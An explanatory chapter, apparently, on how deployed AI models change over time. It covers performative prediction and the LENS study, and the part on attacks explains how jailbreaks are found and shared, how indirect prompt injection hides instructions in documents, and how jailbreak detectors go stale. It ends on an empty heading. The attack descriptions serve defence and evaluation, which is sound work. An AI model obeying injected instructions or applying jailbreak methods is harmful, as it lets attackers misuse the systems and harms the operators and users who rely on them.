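Safety training has a similar problem. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests largely through examples, many of which look like chats where a person asks for something harmful and the model declines. When a model works as an agent, the harmful step may be one of forty, and no single message may ask for it openly. Suppose the shop's assistant has learned to refuse refunds to customers without a receipt, and the shop then lets it read incoming email and issue refunds itself. The same request may now arrive as a line in a forwarded form saying that a refund is due. Although such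 text is common in pretraining data, nothing in the refusal examples resembles it.

A high refusal rate in chat therefore may or may not carry over to agent work. The shop can only find out by testing the assistant with its tools connected and recording both what it does and what it writes. This test is worth running even when the chat results are good, because some fine-tuned models look safe in chat but behave unsafely as agents.

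### When the model changes its own traffic

Ordinary users, like attackers, react to a model. They return with the tasks it did well and take the others elsewhere. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes the data it is about. For instance, drivers who see a forecast of heavy traffic on one road switch to another.

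The theory replaces the fixed distribution of data with one that depends on the model. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on a data point z. The quantity that matters is the *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

which is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. Changing θ now has two effects, since it alters both the answers and the questions.

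The shop's old model succeeded on 84.5% of requests when 30% of them were hard. If engineers raised its success rate on hard requests from 60% to 75% and left the rate on routine ones at 95%, the overall rate would rise to 89% on the same mix of requests. But suppose trade customers then noticed the improvement and brought their difficult orders to the chat window instead of phoning, so that hard requests made up 60% of the total. The overall rate would be 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75 = 83%, lower than before the improvement, even though the model did no worse on either type of request.

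The reverse is more dangerous because it looks like success. Suppose the engineers do nothing, and trade customers give up on the assistant and go back to the phone. Hard requests fall to 10% of the chat traffic, and the success rate on the dashboard climbs from 84.5% to 91.5%, the same as in testing.

Many operators retrain their models on recent traffic, which closes the loop:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θₜ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

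Each new model is the best one for the traffic that the previous model attracted. If this process settles, it reaches a *performatively stable* point, where the model is the best available for the traffic it attracts itself. Such a model need not have the lowest performative risk. Once the trade customers have gone, the logs contain few hard requests, so retraining does little to improve the model on them, and the trade customers have no reason to come back. The shop could stay at that point indefinitely, with a model that fits its current traffic well but doesn't win those customers back.

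Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far D(θ), the data distribution produced by deploying model θ, moves for a given change in θ, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A large language model's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so the guarantee does not apply. The basic theory also assumes that D depends only on the current model, but customers also remember bad experiences with earlier ones. The distinction between a model that suits its traffic and one that serves the people who might have used it still applies to language models.

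Evidence of the loop in real services is only suggestive. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes existing users' growing activity to better models and to people discovering new uses. After the company released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia requests, which were already growing, rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, and to more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia.

Users also choose different models for different tasks. Among paying users of the Claude website, Anthropic found that 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, its most capable class of model at the time of the study, compared with 45% of educational tasks. A model's traffic therefore depends partly on which other models are available. When a stronger model is released, users may move their hard requests to it, and the existing model's success rate may then rise even though the model hasn't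 changed.

Requests for information or advice fit the pattern less conclusively. Chatterji and colleagues found that these requests were growing faster than requests to produce something, and that users seemed more satisfied with the results. (The figure behind the title *From asking to doing* compares use at work with use outside work, so it doesn't show the later reversal that the title suggests.) People may be doing more of what works, but they may equally have had more such questions anyway, or have moved their production work to other tools. To separate these explanations, a provider would have to give similar users different models and compare how their requests changed.

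### How much does a change of users cost? The LENS study

Usage studies count what people ask but seldom measure how well a model trained on one group's requests serves another group. Seegmiller and Preum tried to measure this at scale with a method called LENS. They used WildChat, about a million conversations from a service that gave users free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for permission to use their data. They kept conversations labelled as English, removed duplicate prompts, and took only the opening message and first reply from each, which left 479,000 pairs.

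They then split the pairs by time, user group and place. The time split has 12 equal blocks, which they call months. For the user groups, they sorted IP addresses by how early each had appeared and how many prompts it sent per day, which gave eight usable groups. The place split covers nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing training data from one block, group or place with test prompts from another produced 192 settings.

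Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They trained each one separately on 27 sets of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts with the OpenAI replies, which produced 81 models. In every setting, they compared one of these models with what they call an oracle, a model of the same type whose training data came from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

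To measure how far apart the prompts were, LENS relies mainly on MAUVE, a score that other researchers designed for comparing machine-written with human text. MAUVE turns each text into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters, and records what share of each collection falls into each cluster. The result is two histograms, P for the training prompts and Q for the test prompts. The usual way to compare histograms is the KL divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another, but it becomes infinite if a cluster is empty on one side only. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a blend of the two:

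R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

The score is the area under the curve traced by the points (exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ))) as λ runs from 0 to 1, where c is a fixed constant. Identical histograms score 1, and collections with almost nothing in common score close to 0. Pairs of random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 on average, so that is the expected score when there is no shift.

| | Time | User group | Place |
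|---|---|---|---|
| Number of settings | 64 | 56 | 72 |
| MAUVE (higher means more alike) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Visitor lost | 44% | 87% | 88% |
| Visitor won | 37% | 2% | 1% |
| Tied | 16% | 9% | 9% |
| Lost, leaving out ties | 54% | 98% | 99% |

The abstract describes "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the loss rates in the table, where a loss rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the home model. It does not measure how far accuracy fell or how many answers were bad, because a model that gives a slightly less detailed answer every time loses every comparison.

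Loss rates should be compared with the rate expected for equally good models. If two such models tied as often as the models in the time settings did, each would lose about 41% of the comparisons. The visiting models lost 44%, so their disadvantage over time was real on average but modest. It was smallest for Llama, which lost 44% and won 40%.

Seegmiller and Preum report that the loss tends to grow with the gap between training and testing. Any such growth must be small, however, because the loss rates of the time settings have a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what chance alone produces with 100 prompts per setting.

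LENS compares the old model with one trained on the new users' prompts, running both on the same new traffic, so it estimates what an operator would gain by having trained on those prompts. It also doesn't measure a drop in the sense of the shop's formula, which runs the same old model on old and new traffic. The old model could lose nearly every comparison in LENS while answering the new users just as well as it answers its original users.

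### Why distance did not predict loss

By MAUVE, prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different times, yet models tested on a user group they weren't trained on lost twice as often as models tested on a different time. The other three measures in LENS (one based on how typical a new prompt is of the old ones, one on shared phrases and one on how unlikely the prompts are under the model) also rated user groups as the most alike. By the last of these, different groups were even slightly more alike than random samples. When user groups were compared only with each other, and places only with each other, lower similarity often went with more losses. But models trained on Tokyo prompts and tested on Californian ones, with a MAUVE of 0.54, lost 77% of the time, while the time settings had the same average MAUVE and a loss rate of 44%.

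Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how the home models were trained. For user groups and places, the home model trained only on data from the group or place in the test, and the visitor trained on none of it. For time, the home model trained on a sample of everything up to and including the test month. For example, a visitor trained on months 0 to 3 would be compared on month 7 with a home model trained on months 0 to 7. The months are equal in size, so about half of the home model's examples come from the visitor's four months and only an eighth come from month 7. The two models should therefore perform similarly. Training the home model on month 7 alone would have made the comparison with the other settings fairer, and the home model might have outperformed the visitor by more.

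Better OpenAI replies in one group's data cannot explain the near-total defeats, because each group's model was tested on both its own group's prompts and other groups' prompts, and the model trained on the tested group's data almost always won. Repetition is a likelier cause. When Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts by hand, they found that heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. Removing exact duplicates does not remove these near-copies. If a few people supply much of a group's traffic, near-copies of the test prompts will appear in the training data of that group's model but not in the other model's.

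The comparison between places may have the same problem. Two of the Pennsylvania examples ask for scripts about college football, and two from Massachusetts ask for vividly detailed stories. These requests look more like the habits of particular people than of whole states. Splitting each group's data by user, so that nobody appears in both training and test data, would show how much of the advantage of training and testing on the same group remains.

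The study also describes directly how prompts changed, but only from the hand-read sample. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer, while earlier ones were more casual. Occasional users asked about a wider range of things than heavy users did. Seegmiller and Preum present these differences as hypotheses. They paired the most typical training prompts with the least typical test prompts, which would exaggerate the contrast.

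The study's results may not fully apply to other models. All three models are small and started as base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Almost all of their training as assistants consisted of 5,000 to 10,000 examples from one group. Commercial assistants learn from far more varied requests, which should make them less sensitive to who is asking. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not help in LENS, but that range is too narrow to support conclusions about the largest models.

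GPT-4o was the only judge, and it may not have followed its instructions to ignore the length and order of the answers. There are also no human ratings to show how much worse the losing answers were. WildChat's data come from one free service whose users had agreed to share their conversations, and they end in May 2024, before agents became common. LENS uses only opening messages, so its results don't cover long conversations.

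The appliance shop's assistant resembles these models more than a general chatbot does, because the shop fine-tuned it on a narrow set of old conversations. The shop could repeat the useful part of the experiment by fine-tuning a second copy on trade customers' chats, leaving some customers out of the training data entirely. Staff would then mark both copies' answers to those customers as right or wrong. The shop would learn how many more requests the retrained assistant would resolve, which a loss rate doesn't measure.

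## What changes when people choose inputs in order to make the model fail?

A trade customer who pastes a difficult invoice into the appliance shop's chat window wants the assistant to succeed. If the assistant fails on one such invoice in a hundred, a random sample of trade customers' messages gives a good estimate of that rate. Someone who wants an undeserved refund tries one wording after another until the assistant fails, then reuses the wording that worked and perhaps posts it on a forum. From then on, the frequency of the failure depends on how often people seek undeserved refunds, however rare the wording was before.

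Suppose that one in a thousand of the wordings an attacker might try would work. The chance that n independent tries include at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

or about 1% for ten tries and 63% for a thousand. If a hundred people make ten tries each and keep the results to themselves, each has a 1% chance of a refund. If they share, there is a 63% chance that somebody finds a wording all hundred can use. Real attackers usually need fewer tries, because they read each reply and adjust the next attempt.

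A model's failure rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its failure rate under attack. Much of the evidence concerns *jailbreaks*, inputs that people write to make a model give answers its developers trained it to refuse. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave models the same hazardous requests twice, once plainly and once with publicly known jailbreaks applied. They call the resulting drop in the share of safe answers the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models did worse under attack, according to MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the benchmark. The gap may understate the danger from new attacks, since developers could already train against public ones.

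More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097) between models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the success of attacks from a public competition. The institute attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

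Averaging success rates over several attacks can also understate the risk. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, reports tests on a software agent in which one defence cut the success rate of three kinds of attack to 0% but let two others succeed 66% and 46% of the time. The average over those five is 22%, but an attacker who knows all five will use the one that works 66% of the time.

### Hostile text in documents and tool results

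The attacker may not be the person typing. In *prompt injection*, a model treats text from an attacker as instructions. The injection is *indirect* if the text is in a document, web page, email or tool result that the application later puts in the prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish attackers who only control content that the system may read from those who can send many queries and learn from the replies. An attacker who only controls content could hide an instruction in an invoice that a trade customer forwards to the shop in good faith, and a filter that reads only what the customer typed would miss it.

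Indirect attacks also spread differently from jailbreaks, which work only when somebody sends them. A planted web page reaches every user whose question brings it up in a search, even if the question is harmless. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. A chatbot without tools can only write something it shouldn't, but the shop's assistant can issue refunds.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that testing before release cannot remove such attacks, so operators must monitor the running system. They propose checking for documents that dominate search results across unrelated conversations, sudden edits to retrieved pages, and commands in tool output that should contain only data. For example, if a delivery-date field contains an instruction to the assistant, the shop has good reason to be suspicious. Attackers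 who know about these checks can try to avoid them, so operators need to revise the checks too.

### How quickly does a jailbreak detector go out of date?

When somebody discovers a jailbreak and shares it, the developer blocks it and users move on to another. Retraining a large model for every new jailbreak would be slow and expensive, so many operators add a detector, a smaller model that reads each prompt and flags attacks.

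*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how this turnover affects a detector. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, which LENS also used. The jailbreaks are all "universal", meaning that each contains a reusable part, the exploit, which a user can combine with any harmful request.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect jailbreaks, using human-labelled prompts from the first month, and tested it on prompts from the following nine months. When the model was set to flag 0.1% of benign prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the last month.

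They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the next version trained on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. This cut the false negative rate, averaged over the nine months, from about 4% to 0.3%, again at a 0.1% false positive rate. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

The detector could learn from its own answers because the jailbreaks in this dataset changed gradually. A new jailbreak was usually similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to recognise it. Once it was in the training set, the next version of the detector could recognise wordings that differed a little more from the earlier ones.

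The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. With only one week of human-labelled data, the self-trained detector could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly, 4.4% when retrained monthly and 4.5% when retrained every two months, which was no better than never retraining. A detector that started with the same week of data but was retrained weekly on correct labels missed 0.2%.

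Averages over ten runs support the advantage of weekly retraining, but the 5.5% for the last month comes from a single run. The larger uncertainty is how closely the dataset resembles real attacks.

The timeline is partly a reconstruction. Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks at random from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They drew ten for each day, and each draw was equally likely to represent a novice or an experienced user. They assumed that novices choose exploits in proportion to their total votes and that experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. An exploit enters the data only on the day its votes peaked, so its earlier use is missing. Total votes also change slowly, which may make the turnover look more gradual than it was. Because so few exploits supply so many attacks, much of the test combines new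 requests with wordings the retrained detector has already seen.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. A real attacker whose message gets blocked can rephrase it until it passes. Their data exclude attacks that unfold over several messages, and most of the jailbreaks come from different websites than the benign prompts do, so the detector may have partly learned to tell the sites apart. The study is good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse over time and that low-effort retraining can keep up with gradual change, but much weaker evidence that a detector in use today would miss only 0.3% of jailbreaks.

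### What the error rates mean in daily traffic

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are jailbreak attempts. The table applies the rates above, all at a 0.1% false positive rate, to this traffic.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, at the start | 2 | 998 | 999 |
| Trained once, nine months later | 55 | 945 | 999 |
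| Retrained weekly, average | 3 | 997 | 999 |

Even with the new detector, half the flagged requests are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber attacks 999 to 1. If there were only ten attacks a day, the detector would still flag about 1,000 harmless requests, and staff would review roughly a hundred of them for each real attack. An operator who blocks every flagged request turns away the users who sent the harmless ones.

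The detector's decline would also be hard to notice. Missed attacks rise from 2 to 55, but total flags fall by less than 3%, from 1,997 to 1,944. A slightly quiet day would have the same effect. To see the decline, the operator would have to look for attacks among the requests the detector passed.

Flagging more requests would help little. With the false positive rate raised to 1%, the detector retrained weekly missed an average of 0.2% of jailbreaks instead of 0.3%. In this example, the detector would catch one more attack each day but flag nearly 9,000 more harmless requests.

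The table's figures are reliable for tomorrow only if tomorrow's attacks resemble today's. But the 55 missed attacks may all use the same exploit, and the people using it will notice that it works. If they post it and the other attackers switch to it, the detector could miss nearly all 1,000 attacks the next day.

### Catching attacks by what they do

Retraining a detector on its own labels cannot help it catch an attack unlike any it has seen, because it will probably label the attack harmless and the next version will learn that label. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on the output of two programs that search automatically for text that gets past a model's refusals. Neither kind of attack was in the dataset, and the detector caught 9% of one and 12% of the other.

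Their second method, Active Monitoring, tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. It starts only when an automatic filter classifies a model's reply as harmful. Another language model separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request. The monitor then adds the exploit to ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

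Using different types of harm rules out a common false alarm. Sometimes the monitor fails to remove the original request completely, and the small model answers it instead of the substituted one. All ten replies may then be harmful, but they will contain the same type of harm. Only an exploit that works with new requests produces several types.

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The detector, which was retrained weekly, missed only 0.2% of all attempts at the same false positive rate. On the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, however, the monitor caught 40% and 59% of all attempts, four to five times as many as the detector. The monitor's performance also stayed constant over the ten months.

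The detector can block familiar attacks before the model answers. The monitor can't, because it needs a harmful reply first, then ten more replies for each suspected attack. Piet and colleagues consider the monitor's false positive rate too high for labelling training data automatically. They suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who can add the real ones to the detector's training set.

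The shop could adapt the idea to refunds. Whenever the assistant issued a refund code, a program could attach the customer's wording to ten test orders that don't qualify, each for a different reason. If the assistant issued codes for most of them, the wording would almost certainly be a trick, even if it looked nothing like the one on the forum.

### Have defences held up since 2025?

Some defences have become much harder to beat. The AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak and apply it to the earlier system. Breaking the later one took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Still, the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the two attacks worked about equally well once found. If the new jailbreak becomes public and the developer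 doesn't block it, later attackers won't have to repeat the work of finding it.

Developers can block a jailbreak only on systems they control. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep running the old copy, and a jailbreak that works on it will keep working. The institute also found that people can cheaply remove the refusals from such models altogether.

Progress has been uneven among companies too. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Its testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but could not get past those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the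 time in at least one area of misuse.

A model that withstands one search for jailbreaks may still fail under another. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's result is better read as a lower bound on the resources an attacker would need using FAR.AI's methods than as proof that no jailbreak existed.

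FAR.AI's comparison of two Grok versions shows that a defence can improve in only one area. With expert guidance, its testers found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In every other area, they found at least as many as before. A company that retested only the biology jailbreaks would have concluded that the new version was safer.

Benchmarks of known attacks need updating for the same reason. MLCommons (2026) plans to revise its list of attack types periodically as new ones emerge, while keeping the overall structure stable. These aims conflict to some extent. An unchanged set of attacks gives scores that are comparable from year to year, but it covers less and less of what attackers do. Adding new attacks can lower a model's score even when the model hasn't changed.

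Defenders can respond faster if they learn about jailbreaks early. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and in July 2026 it proposed a scale for rating their severity. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find and stays confidential gets the lowest score for ease of discovery, and one that is already public gets the highest, so publishing a jailbreak can immediately raise its severity.

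A suspected jailbreak can also disrupt a service for all its users. On 12 June 2026, days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. AI Frontiers attributes the controls to an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyber tasks. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day with further safeguards (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

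Stronger safeguards also affect harmless users. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block dangerous requests, but they also block requests that are probably, though not clearly, harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider than for its earlier models, accepting more false positives to miss fewer attacks.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the model's release. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. A student whose biology question the classifier blocked at launch might therefore have got an answer a few weeks later from a model with the same name.

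## How can a model change while its name stays the same?

Retraining a classifier was enough to change which biology questions Fable 5 answered. A provider can also change most other parts of a deployed system without changing the model's name.

### The layers of a deployed system

When a customer asks the appliance shop's assistant about a return, the provider's software first selects the model and server that will handle the message. It adds the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the earlier conversation, and applies settings such as how long the model may reason. The model then uses its weights to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Sampling code picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Filters may check the request or the reply.

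| Layer | What a change can alter |
|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge, skills, tone and refusals |
| System prompt | Length, format, tone, and when the model uses its tools |
| Default settings | How long the model reasons and how varied its wording is |
| Conversation handling | How much of the earlier exchange the model receives |
| Routing | Which model or server answers |
| Filters and tools | Which requests get through, and what the model can look up or do |
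| Numerical precision | The probabilities of tokens, usually by tiny amounts |
| Sampling code | Which token the software picks |
| Hardware and compiler | The order and precision of the arithmetic, and so the probabilities |

Settings can matter a good deal. The software turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, so a provider could make replies less varied by lowering the default. Customers can't always override such a default. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperatures.

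Precision matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose their probabilities are 0.4010 and 0.4005. In the 16-bit format that Claude models use to calculate token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), both round to about 0.4004. In a 32-bit format, the first is still ahead. One different token early in a reply can eventually lead to a different answer.

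### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

Providers offer aliases, which they can point at new versions, and snapshots, which are dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. In 2023, "gpt-4" was an alias and "gpt-4-0314" was a snapshot from March. OpenAI admitted that July that a new version might do worse on some tasks, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. For that reason, it let customers pin a fixed version. It also promised not to make changes that would affect a pinned model's outputs, a promise that a user quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

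Some models are available only under an alias. OpenAI's *chat latest* page describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent, but the only version it lists for "chat-latest" is "chat-latest" itself. That name points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. In *Feature Request*, a thread about an earlier alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest", researchers asked for a dated version so that their published results would stay reproducible. Another user had found that only this model gave the output they needed, but could not pin it to a fixed version.

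A model name without a date can refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's list of model names gives a dated version for GPT-5.5 but not for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the same names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the shop had tested GPT-6 Sol on photographs of broken vacuum cleaners on 23 September, its results would have been for a version that OpenAI changed two days later.

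Pinning a snapshot only postpones the change, because providers retire old versions. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised ones, such as chat variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 has a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and its recommended replacement is GPT-5.6 Sol, released three years after the snapshot. A customer who switched directly from one to the other would get all the differences at once.

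Fine-tuned models depend on the same schedule, since they stop working when OpenAI retires their base model. A shop that fine-tuned its assistant through OpenAI also could not repeat the job on a newer model after January 2027, when OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published the first widely read measurement of these changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A customer who had pinned the March snapshot would not have seen the differences, but one who used the plain model name would have seen them when OpenAI switched that name to the June snapshot. The table shows GPT-4's results from the first and later versions of the paper.

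| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers correctly identified (500 numbers) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly (100 questions) | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak added | 78% | 31% |
| Coding answers accepted as written (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Coding answers accepted once stripped of other text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered (1,506 questions) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
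| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered correctly by a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Its score on the primes rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, and it answered slightly more of the sensitive questions. Random sampling causes some differences between any two runs, so Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, they differed on 27%, which is too many for chance to explain.

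The result for primes drew the most attention and was the most misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could tell primes from composites. They therefore tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. On an even mix of primes and composites, both would have scored about 50%.

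They also read the March version's step-by-step answers. Most listed the possible divisors correctly, then ruled them all out without doing any of the divisions. The June version skipped the steps and answered only yes or no.

The fall in coding scores had a different cause. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version tended to wrap its code in the marks that a chat window uses to display a code box. The website that checked the answers rejected anything containing those marks. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had never checked whether the code was right. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and tested the code again. The June version's code was right more often than the March version's, so the apparent collapse came from its failure to follow the format instruction.

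Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a provider seldom repeats pretraining, which gives a model most of its abilities, but regularly fine-tunes it, which changes how it responds to particular prompts. After an update, a model may still have an ability but need a different prompt to use it. They concluded that the paper showed that behaviour had changed but gave no evidence that abilities had been lost.

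That conclusion seems right for coding and somewhat less certain for primes. In the current version of the paper, which adds composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. On an even mix of primes and composites, a model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as the June figure, but one that always answered "prime" could not reach 84%. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas an ordinary selection would include many even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to recognise.

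For a business, the distinction between behaviour and ability may not help much, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. If the shop's refund program accepts only "[yes]", an answer of "[Yes]" stops every refund. With the search agent, the March version had the formatting problem. In one example, it found the right answer but didn't use the format the agent's software required, so the user got an error message.

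Accuracy on the medical exam fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. So at most about 8% of the questions went from right to wrong, and at most 4% went from wrong to right. A customer who relied on the answers to the first group would have found the new version much worse than its score suggests.

### Three serving bugs in 2025

Answers can get worse even if the weights don't change. In August and early September 2025, three bugs overlapped in the software that serves Claude. Anthropic runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own adjustments.

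The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

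The errors were also spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Routing was "sticky", so if a person's first message went to the wrong server, their follow-ups probably did too. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were affected far less. The share of requests sent to the wrong server peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The same model name therefore had different error rates depending on where the customer had bought access.

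The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

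The third bug affected how Claude chose tokens. Its sampling code keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99. Each model runs across many chips, so the software has to compare probabilities computed on different chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. Some operations used 16-bit arithmetic and others used 32-bit, so they ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

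In late August 2025 Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. The company confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

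Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and they were too noisy to reveal a small decline. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in routing.

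Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they were trying to reproduce. The company has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems customers use.

Simple arithmetic supports the point about noise. If a misrouted request were ten percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.08 points, which few tests could detect. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 1.6 points. But the account and all its figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check how it routed its traffic. The company also denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

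Pinning a version would not have prevented any of this. A snapshot fixes the weights, and all three bugs were elsewhere.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

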